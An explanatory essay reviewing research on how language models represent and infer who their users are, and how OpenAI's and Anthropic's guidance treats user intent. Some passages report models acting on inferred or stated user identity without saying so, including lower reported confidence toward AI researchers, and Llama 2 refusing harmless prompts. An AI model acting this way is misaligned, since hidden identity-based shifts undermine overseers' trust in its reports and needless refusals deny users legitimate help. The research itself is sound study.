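As a language model processes a conversation, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, for every word or word fragment. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries. A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts an attribute from a weighted sum of those entries. For an attribute with two values, the prediction is

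P(a | h) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The researcher collects conversations from users whose attribute is known, fits w and b on some of the conversations, and tests the formula on the rest, without changing the language model.

An accurate probe shows that a researcher can *decode* the attribute from the hidden state. It doesn't show that the model *uses* it. If someone mentions their grandchildren, a network that processes the word for any purpose will carry along evidence of the person's age. Even an untrained network can pass this kind of test. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed a simulation with two hidden quantities through a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities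 almost perfectly. (Their other experiments used vision models, not language models.)

To show that a model uses what it represents about a user, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce did this in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, using a more flexible reader than a probe: a copy of the language model, trained to answer questions about the original's hidden states. One version read a single middle layer and another read every layer, and neither was clearly better at reading users' attributes. They then altered the hidden states until the reader gave a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". This shifted the original model's behaviour when they used the version that read every layer, but mostly didn't when they used the single-layer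 version, even though the reader's answer had changed.

### A user model or a word model

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues reported that linear probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama 2 Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper from the same group (Chen, Wu and colleagues), reports similar directions in several open chatbots and describes them as an interpretable "User Model".

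In a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the co-authors, raised the concern that the probe might be detecting only an association between words and wealth, rather than something the model has inferred about the person. For example, the probe classifies a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, perhaps only because the words "Rolls-Royce" go with wealth.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much the words alone reveal by training ordinary classifiers, without a language model, on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations. The table shows the percentage accuracy of these classifiers and of the original probes.

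| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 |

Garg calls the score from wording the *floor* and asks how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gender probe scores about a quarter of the way from the floor to a ceiling of 100%, and the education probe is slightly below the floor. However, all four probes are within the margin of error of the floor.

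This shows that high probe accuracy doesn't establish that a model has an internal user model, at least on these conversations. Language models wrote them while playing users with assigned attributes, so the text contained many obvious clues to those attributes. An internal user model is still possible, because a network could infer that someone is wealthy and represent that inference, and its probe would still score no better than a word counter on this data.

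Testing on a different source of conversations would be more revealing. When Garg trained the word classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones written by Llama 2 Chat, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. That leaves more room for a probe to do better, but there are no published probe scores for that comparison. Probes did better when the same method was applied to true and false statements. Classifiers trained on the wording of statements about numbers were at chance on statements about translations, while published truth probes scored 97%.

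### When the words and the user disagree

Another way to separate a user's identity from the topics they discuss is to make the two conflict. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, for example, a simulated user introduces himself as a man and then asks about clothing design and other interests stereotypically associated with women. In others, the user states no identity. The introduction is followed by six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

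The researchers trained probes only on the introductions, so the probes couldn't learn the stereotypes from their training data. They also prompted the models directly, by asking "What is my race?", and indirectly, by requesting a story about the user at a festival from their culture.

When users hadn't stated an identity, stereotypical topics strongly affected how the probe classified them. By the end of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly about the user's identity, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But when Llama wrote a story about a festival, it included Korean street food and K-pop.

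When users stated their identity at the start, the effect was smaller but did not disappear. For Gemma, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one in several sets of conversations, including those with non-binary and white users. In those conversations, it predicted the stereotyped group 56 to 74% of the time and the stated one 24 to 39%. For Llama, the probe's predictions mostly matched what users had said, except on gender, where the probe was wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

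Hobbies are some evidence of a stranger's gender, so a shift isn't irrational in itself, but a reversal is harder to defend. Suppose a listener starts undecided and thinks a man is 1,000 times as likely as a woman to say "I'm a man", while a woman is twice as likely as a man to bring up each of six topics. The odds that the user is a man are 1,000 / 2⁶, or about 16 to 1, so the listener should still be 94% sure. Real interests tend to go together, so six of them are weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

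These users stated who they were before the stereotypes appeared, so the experiment doesn't test whether a user can correct a model that has already guessed wrong. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post about the small model Llama 3.2 3B, comes closer to testing this. It reports that the age encoded in the model's hidden states switched as soon as a new user was announced in the conversation. That is encouraging, but replacing one user with another isn't quite the same as correcting a mistake about the same user.

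Neplenbroek and colleagues also pushed the hidden states towards the identity the user had stated, which worked well. When the user had not stated an identity, pushing the hidden states towards "no information" did not work well, and the models' indirect answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

All the probe results are limited because the researchers inserted "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute, before reading the hidden state. The probe therefore reads what the model represents when the text is about to name the user's gender, which the model may not represent while suggesting a recipe. Without the inserted words, researchers would have to know which part of the text to probe, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* found that inferences about users have no fixed position in the text.

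### Beliefs distilled from conversations

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid planted cues. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B using about 27,000 real conversations from WildChat and 31,000 adversarial prompts from another collection.

The researchers began by asking each model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, continent, income, mood, trust in AI and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. The researchers varied the wording, rotated the answer options and averaged the model's probabilities. These averages show the attributes the model assigns to the user when asked, which may not match the actual person.

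Next they took the model's hidden state at the end of the conversation and compressed its 4,096 numbers to 128, which they call the *user vector*. A second copy of the same model, which hadn't seen the conversation, received only this vector and the questions, so its only information about the user came from the vector. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy's answers matched the first's as closely as possible.

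Probes on the user vector recovered the model's top answer 75 to 77% of the time, compared with 79 to 80% for the full hidden state and about 40% for random numbers. Random numbers are a weak comparison after Garg's result, because a classifier trained on the wording might also predict many of the model's answers. Editing the vector gives better evidence. Changing Llama's user vector from one value of an attribute to another flipped the model's answers about that attribute in 78% of cases, against 13% for random changes of the same size, and wording can't explain this difference. The edits weren't precise, though, because they also flipped answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time.

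Holmov and colleagues then compared two kinds of probe, one trained on planted statements such as "I don't have much money", much as in the stereotype study, and the other trained on the conversations. The table shows F1 scores that weight rare and common answers equally, with chance at about 0.34.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Statements | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
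| Statements | Conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Conversations | Statements | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Conversations | Conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

A probe that is nearly perfect on planted statements is therefore close to useless on conversations. The researchers conclude that a model may represent an attribute the user declares differently from one it has inferred from the conversation. Some of the drop may also come from how the right answers were set. For the statements, the right answer is what the user declared, while for the conversations it is whatever the model chose from a list. The list had no option for "can't tell", so many of those choices must have been near guesses.

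*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias (2026)* provides independent evidence that the type of cue matters. It reports that different cues for the same demographic group change a model's behaviour in different ways, with dialect differing most from the others. A study that uses only one type of cue may therefore be measuring the model's response to that cue rather than to the demographic group.

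### The default user

The user vectors in this study point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their overall mean. The researchers estimate that about 20% of each vector is specific to the user. They treat the mean as the model's *default user* and decode it with their probes. In all three models, the probes classify the default user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, neutral in mood and benign, but only "benign" has high confidence (0.98).

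This profile is an average, so few real users may match it. If each of the six traits held independently for 60% of users, fewer than 5% would have all six.

It is also not a prior in the sense of what the model assumes before reading anything. Holmov and colleagues say that the conversations probably shaped it, because WildChat records ordinary use, so the mean reflects the users a model expects across real interactions and not a neutral starting point. Probability theory supports the general point. Averaging a model's beliefs about an attribute a over many conversations c gives

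Σ P(a | c) P(c)

where P(c) is how often each conversation occurs in the collection. For a model whose beliefs are accurate, the sum is simply the share of users in that collection who have the attribute. If 70% of them are men, the average belief will be 0.7 for "male", even if the model starts each conversation with no leaning at all. A collection of conversations with nurses in Manila would produce a different default user from the same network.

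The explanation fits "benign" less well. More than half of the collection consisted of adversarial prompts, yet benign intent was the only trait the probes decoded with confidence. Many adversarial prompts disguise their purpose, so the models may have represented their writers as benign. The models may also lean towards "benign" regardless of the prompts. Running the same analysis on WildChat alone would help separate these two possibilities.

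Conversations that reveal almost nothing about the user would give a better estimate of the prior. Other studies include some results of this kind, but those results conflict. The table covers only Llama 3.1 models.

| How the researchers looked | Who the user appears to be |
|---|---|
| Decoding the mean user vector (Holmov and colleagues) | Male, European |
| Asking questions whose answers depend on the user's country (Choi and colleagues) | American |
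| Asking for a story about the user (Choi and colleagues) | Nearly always female |
| Probing for age as a conversation went on (Neplenbroek and colleagues) | A child |

Asking for a story probably elicits the conventions of fiction, and the age probe may be unreliable on text unlike its training examples. Still, these discrepancies make it hard to say that a model has a single default user. Each method measures a de facto prior for one kind of question, and the assumption that matters for a request is the one the model makes while handling it.

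### Acting on inferences without stating them

The Llama model that wrote the festival story has eight billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to act on an inference that it leaves out when asked directly. It is less clear whether larger models do this more.

Choi and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1. To find out what a model had inferred about a user, they looked at answers that depend on the inference. For example, a model asked where to renew a driving licence may name an office in Tokyo, which shows that it assumed the user lives there. They call such an assumption a *revealed belief*. On real conversations with the 8B model, their reader matched the revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. It matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, so it seems to track what the model assumed, including its mistakes.

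The table shows how often each method identified users' actual gender, in percent.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the hidden states | 61 | 47 |
| Asking the model directly | 56 | 26 |

The larger model stated much less than the researchers could read from it. When they gave it multiple-choice options, its direct answers were right only 6% of the time. The two sizes answered about different sets of conversations, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The researchers couldn't check whether the information the 70B model left unstated affected its responses, because every question they tried on the real conversations biased its assumptions. There is therefore no evidence that the larger model used more of this information than the smaller one, although it left more unstated. Similar readings are possible in much stronger models: according to Anthropic's Transformer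 Circuits Thread, a method that translates hidden states into written descriptions surfaces traits such as a user's gender in models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

*User awareness in frontier models* (2026), another Transluce study, provides better evidence about behaviour in recent models. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, including ordinary Americans, celebrities and well-known AI researchers. The model saw the user's email address and a note of their name and occupation. None of the tasks depended on who was asking. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to follow through.

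Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident on average with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. The drop was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Across 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The researchers could see only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which may omit mentions of the user.

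These results show that newer models act on a user's identity while mentioning it less. The study compared model versions, not sizes, so it doesn't show that size is the reason, and the shifts didn't grow steadily from older models to newer ones. The prompt also stated the user's identity, so the study didn't test whether models can infer that a user is a novice from a few clumsy sentences and then treat them as one without comment.

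### From who is asking to what they mean

Knowing who is asking helps a model interpret a request only when different people mean different things by it. For kinds of user s, the probability of an intent m given the words u is

P(m | u) = Σ P(m | u, s) P(s | u)

Suppose that 90% of busy executives who type "give me the short version" want a summary, compared with 20% of authors with a word limit, and that the rest want their text trimmed. A model that assigns a 73% probability to the user being an executive rather than an author should assign a 71% probability to a summary. If the probability of an executive were only 40%, the probability of a summary would be 48%, and trimming would be the better guess. Now suppose that 72% of men and 70% of women who type the phrase want a summary. Even raising the probability that the user is a man from 0% to 100% should raise the model's estimate by only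 two percentage points.

For most requests, most of the attributes in these studies reveal little about what the user wants. A model could represent a user's age, gender and income accurately and in detail and still be unable to infer which document they want. Occupation, expertise and the reason for asking would usually reveal more, but the last two are harder to label.

Holmov and colleagues include an attribute called "user intent", but it covers only whether the user means well. They found that a model's inference about this attribute affects whether it refuses a request. However, a model can classify a user as well-meaning with high confidence without identifying what the user wants.

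In a few examples, a model's guess about the user may shape how it interprets the request. Choi and colleagues describe a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model answers in euros, using its guess about the user to fill in the currency they left out. In an illustration from Holmov and colleagues, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low makes a model recommend cheaper travel. This is a better interpretation of what the user wants if they had an unstated budget, but it could also come from a loose association between low income and cheap hotels that would appear whatever the user had asked for.

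*Implicit Personalization in Language Models (2024)* uses questions whose answers differ between British and American users, such as "What color is a football?", and varies the spelling and vocabulary to hint at where the user comes from. A model could still connect "colour" with round footballs directly, without representing the user's nationality. To rule that out, a researcher would have to keep the wording fixed and change only the nationality represented in the model's hidden states. The answer about the football should then change, while the answer to a question that means the same in both countries should not.

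## What developers tell models to assume about users

Developers sometimes give instructions on how to interpret an ambiguous question, such as what colour a football is. In 2022 OpenAI told the people who rated its models' responses that "football" shouldn't mean American football. Guidance like this is evidence of the prior over user intent that a developer wants a model to have. The model's actual prior may be different, because training may not succeed in turning the guidance into behaviour.

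### What InstructGPT's raters were told

OpenAI wrote the football instruction for InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on an OpenAI web page. The contractors had to try to infer what each customer wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

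The skipped prompts are the ones where a model most needs to learn to ask for clarification. Without them, InstructGPT trained mainly on requests that someone had found clear enough to answer. This may be one reason models are reluctant to ask questions, along with raters' preference for direct answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also published an excerpt from the instructions for their final evaluations. Raters were to count an output as helpful if it answered the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it". If a user's instruction was too confusing, a helpful output would ask for clarification and explain the problem. Outputs weren't supposed to invent context. For example, a reply to a pasted email shouldn't say that the user is busy now but free next weekend, although the model could invent details when asked to write an email to Socrates. In borderline cases, raters were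 to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The football instruction lowers the prior for one reading, regardless of what share of customers meant it. The rule for borderline cases instead encourages raters to consult their own wishes, which may differ from the user's.

Of the 19 raters who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters could misread what a prompt's writer intended. They found that raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and that new raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT probably didn't just learn the quirks of 40 people. But the new raters came from the same vendors, and if both groups misread a prompt in the same way, only the customer who wrote it could have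 pointed that out.

The published excerpt also differs from the instructions that shaped the model. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first during training data collection, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### One response for everyone who might be asking

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, is addressed to the model and sets out how it should behave and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what someone wants, and to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user says "give me the short version", it would be too literal to return a single sentence because nothing could be shorter, and too liberal to rewrite the argument for a new audience.

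Claude usually can't verify who is writing. Anthropic therefore suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. In the notation used for Bayes' rule, this means choosing the response y that maximises

Σ P(m | u) V(y, m)

Here V(y, m) is the value of response y when the sender's intent is m, including its effects on other people.

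Suppose people ask how to delete everything in a folder from the command line. Nine in ten know what the folder contains, but one in ten has forgotten that it holds the only copy of a file they want to keep. The table gives made-up values for three responses.

| Response | Knows the contents (90%) | Has forgotten a file (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 10 | −50 | 4.0 |
| The command, with a line advising them to check the folder first | 9 | 8 | 8.9 |
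| A question about whether they have a backup | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |

Giving the command alone is best for the most common sender, but adding the warning is better for the group as a whole. The command alone would be the best choice only if fewer than one sender in 59 had forgotten something. Yet if the senders ranked the three responses themselves, the command alone would win the Borda count, which standard preference learning follows, because nine in ten would rank it first.

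A model that adds the warning may therefore assign a high probability to this user knowing what is in the folder. Likewise, a researcher can't infer a model's prior for bad intent from refusals without knowing how much harm the model predicts. According to the constitution, some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to fulfil even if most senders mean harm, because the harm would be small or the benefits large.

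Anthropic's exercise also requires numbers that the constitution doesn't supply. The constitution explains how to use a prior over intent, but Claude has to get most of the prior's content, such as the 10% in the folder example, from what it learned about people in pretraining and tuning.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

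OpenAI also limits how far a model should go in inferring what users want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a purely literal model fails in cases users didn't anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Even strong confidence about the user's considered wishes is only a reason to speak up and doesn't authorise the model to act.

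Mowshowitz summarises the guidance for ambiguous requests as covering all the readings where possible, seeking clarification as needed or offering a safer alternative. This is close to choosing between asking, answering and offering several readings, but it leaves out the drawbacks of each, which would determine the best choice.

The Spec also contains many defaults for requests that leave something out. For example, someone who asks for code might want a detailed explanation or just code that runs. A model could in theory work out which is better from general principles, but an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) explains that doing this on the fly is impractical and makes the model less predictable. Predictability is a reason to keep a default even where it isn't the best guess for a particular user, because a user who knows the default can learn to ask for something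 else.

Hints can override some of the defaults, which are called *guidelines*. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. A guideline works much like a prior, since enough evidence from the context can outweigh it. Only an explicit instruction can override the other defaults, however strong the hints are. Mowshowitz reports that this distinction remains in the 2026 version.

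OpenAI's rule about objectivity shows why a developer might want the stricter kind. According to Newsroom America, users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. That inference would often be right, since many people enjoy agreement, but OpenAI still rules out acting on it. A model that followed this rule would therefore sometimes give a response other than the one it expected the user to prefer.

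In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI also told models to assume the best intentions. In one pair of examples, the model refuses a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting but answers one who claims to own a small shop and asks which methods to look out for. A thief could easily make the same claim, so the approach works only because a list of common shoplifting methods is of little use to thieves and some use to shopkeepers.

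Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the revision has increased the difference. On intent, the two companies differ mainly in where they tell a model to start. Anthropic's exercise starts with all the people who could have sent a message, while OpenAI's guidance starts with one person's instructions and context, and with a *chain of command* that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Both approaches would probably lead to the same response to "give me the short version". The responses are more likely to differ when the person asking seems harmless but others who send the same words are not.

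### Whether models follow the guidance

OpenAI acknowledged in both 2025 and 2026 that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. An outside check, *SpecEval* (2025), covers 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements about how models should behave. For each statement, the researchers generated prompts meant to elicit the behaviour and had language models judge the responses. The study found consistency gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees although its guidance called for rational optimism, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

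That figure covers many kinds of behaviour, so it gives little idea of how well models follow guidance about intent. The models tested are also several generations old. OpenAI has since built its own test suite and released it in March, before the latest revision (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't reveal a model's prior, since models with quite different priors can interpret a request the same way.

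### The cost of suspecting harmless users

Developers' guidance on good faith matters because a model that overestimates bad intent will refuse people who mean no harm. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model trained to refuse some instructions might generalise too far and refuse harmless ones.

Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to test for the problem. It has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to close a program. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer.

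Llama 2 seems to have refused these requests because it reacted to words like "kill" without taking the rest of the sentence into account. A high prior for bad intent is a weaker explanation. Someone planning violence would have no reason to ask about a Python process, so the likelihood of those words given violent intent is close to zero, and even a very suspicious listener should conclude that the user is a programmer.

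The prior matters more when harmless and malicious users would send the same request. Suppose that answering a harmless user does 1 unit of good and answering a malicious one does 100 units of harm. A model should then answer if fewer than one sender in 101 is malicious. If the true share is one in 1,000, answering 100,000 requests does 99,900 units of good and 10,000 units of harm, for a net benefit of 89,900 units. A model that assumed 2% of senders were malicious would refuse every request and forgo that benefit.

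If each malicious user would do 10,000 units of harm, refusing would be right even at the true rate of one in 1,000. Whether a refusal is needless therefore depends on the estimated harm. XSTest avoids this complication by using prompts whose answers are safe for anyone to have, so it can't measure how models handle the harder cases.

### Why choosing a prior is partly a value judgement

Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance leaves open how common each intent is. Measurement can answer part of this question, but the rest is arguably a value judgement. A model needs a prior to act on an unclear request, data about users don't determine which users that prior should be based on, and the choice affects whose requests the model misreads. If these premises are true, a developer who sets a default is deciding which users to serve less well, even if no one at the company thinks of it that way.

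Developers can't avoid judging what users mean by telling models to defer to them, because a model has to interpret an instruction before it can follow it. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI explains that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reasonable position on obedience, but it doesn't help a model interpret instructions.

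The argument's first premise, that an unclear request needs a prior, looks weakest where the model can ask the user what they meant. If a question is 5% as bad for the user as a wrong answer, and their reply would settle the matter, the model should ask both when its best guess is 60% likely to be right and when it is 90% likely. Two developers who disagree about the prior would then want the same behaviour, so the choice of prior hardly matters when a wrong answer is much worse for the user than a question.

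A model that can ask for clarification still needs a prior, because whether it should ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be right. A model that always asked wouldn't need that probability, but it would burden everyone whose meaning was obvious in order to protect the few who meant something unusual. To ask a useful question, it would also need some idea of what users might want. For example, "Do you want a summary or a light trim?" omits the option a user needs if they want bullet points.

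### Counting what users want

One objection to the second premise is that developers can observe what people want and use those frequencies as the prior. But the frequencies depend on whether developers count requests or customers. Suppose a model gets 10,000 requests for "the short version" in a month. A publishing firm sends 6,000 of them, all for trims. The other 4,000 come from individuals who ask once each, and 3,000 of them want summaries.

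| How the developer counts | Share for a summary |
|---|---|
| Every request equally | 30% |
| At most 200 requests per customer | 71% |
| Every customer equally | 75% |

Ouyang and colleagues limited InstructGPT's prompts to 200 per user ID and excluded data from customers using the model in finished products. Choices like these may be sensible ways to vary the training data, but they also determine whose habits a model learns.

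If the wording of the request favours neither reading, counting every request equally makes a trim the default, and 3,000 people get the wrong document. The other two methods make a summary the default, so only 1,000 people get the wrong document, but the firm also gets the wrong document 6,000 times.

A developer could respond that the aim is to misread as few requests as possible, which means counting every request equally. That aim is defensible, and a developer who adopts it can use the data to choose the default. But it gives the firm 6,000 times as much influence as an individual, and nothing in the data shows that this is fair. In this case the problem is easy to avoid, because the firm could state its preference once in its instructions to the model. The default would then matter only for people who hadn't given such instructions, and for them it should be a summary.

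The model's responses may also partly shape the frequencies, because users whose requests it often misinterprets may stop using it or phrase their requests differently. If a model always responds to "the short version" by trimming the text, users who want a summary will eventually type "summarise this" instead, and the remaining requests for "the short version" will make trimming look like the right default.

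The data is still relevant. If one reading fit 99% of requests, customers and countries, every way of counting would give nearly the same prior. The value judgement matters when groups of users differ, and how often they differ enough to change a default reading is an empirical question.

### Learning each user's habits

A model that remembers its users could give each of them their own prior, which would weaken the premise that a developer's choice decides whose requests are misread. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.3 that a user wants a summary, and gives this starting point as much weight as ten past requests. If the user in fact always wants summaries, and the model finds this out each time, its estimate after n requests is

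(3 + n) / (10 + n)

The user who wants summaries gets the wrong document four times. On the fifth request the estimate is one half, and from the sixth onwards the model returns a summary. Someone who always wants trims gets the right document from the beginning. Personalisation makes the default's unfairness temporary for regular users, but it doesn't help people who use the model once or don't let it keep a history.

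A user's habits can also mislead a model, because the same person may want a summary of a report and a light trim of a poem. The 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history but shouldn't overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request, or give away private information. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the Spec. A user mentions in one chat that she is pregnant, and in another asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message shouldn't reveal the pregnancy, even though it may be the reason for the change. Memory can help a model infer what a user wants, but it also gives the model more to infer, such as who is allowed to know what the user has told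 it.

### Judging people by their group

Without a user's history, a model could base its prior on people who resemble that user. Researchers have found a default user and stereotyped inferences inside models, so something like this may already happen. It is harder to decide whether it should happen than whether the base rates are accurate.

Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B want plain language when they ask for an explanation of a contract, and everyone else wants the technical terms. With 100 people in each group, a model that gives everyone plain language is wrong about 40 people in A and 60 in B. If it follows each group's majority instead, it is wrong about 40 in each, so the total falls from 100 to 80. But the 40 people in B who want plain language no longer get it, because of what most of their group wants. A developer who cares only about the total will use the group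 rates, but one who thinks people shouldn't be treated worse because of their group may not, however accurate the rates are.

People are inconsistent about this kind of inference. Jack Cao and colleagues found in 2019 that people used base rates to judge whether a man or a woman was more likely to hold a certain job, then criticised someone else for making the same judgement. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on versions of the same tasks.

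In their first experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the probability of each arrangement, was told that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated what percentage of male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine each model's first estimate (its prior) with these percentages (its likelihoods), and compared the result with its second estimate. Across 420 sessions per model, both models came close to the Bayesian answer, as people had.

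This is weak evidence that the models used their priors correctly, because the priors barely mattered. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies that whoever performed the surgery was the doctor, whatever the base rates for men and women. Question order also affected the answers. Claude gave the Bayesian answer of 100% in all 210 sessions when it had to estimate the likelihoods first, but its median answer was 95% when it started with the priors.

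In other experiments, the models assessed the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had made the same kind of judgement. They condemned the person, as people had, but more strongly. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because calculating a probability in a puzzle is different from voicing it about a colleague. The models are also old, and the tasks concern occupations, not what someone means by a request. Even so, the results suggest that asking a model how it treats its users may be misleading, because it could condemn the use of group base rates when a person describes it and still rely on them when choosing how to explain a contract.
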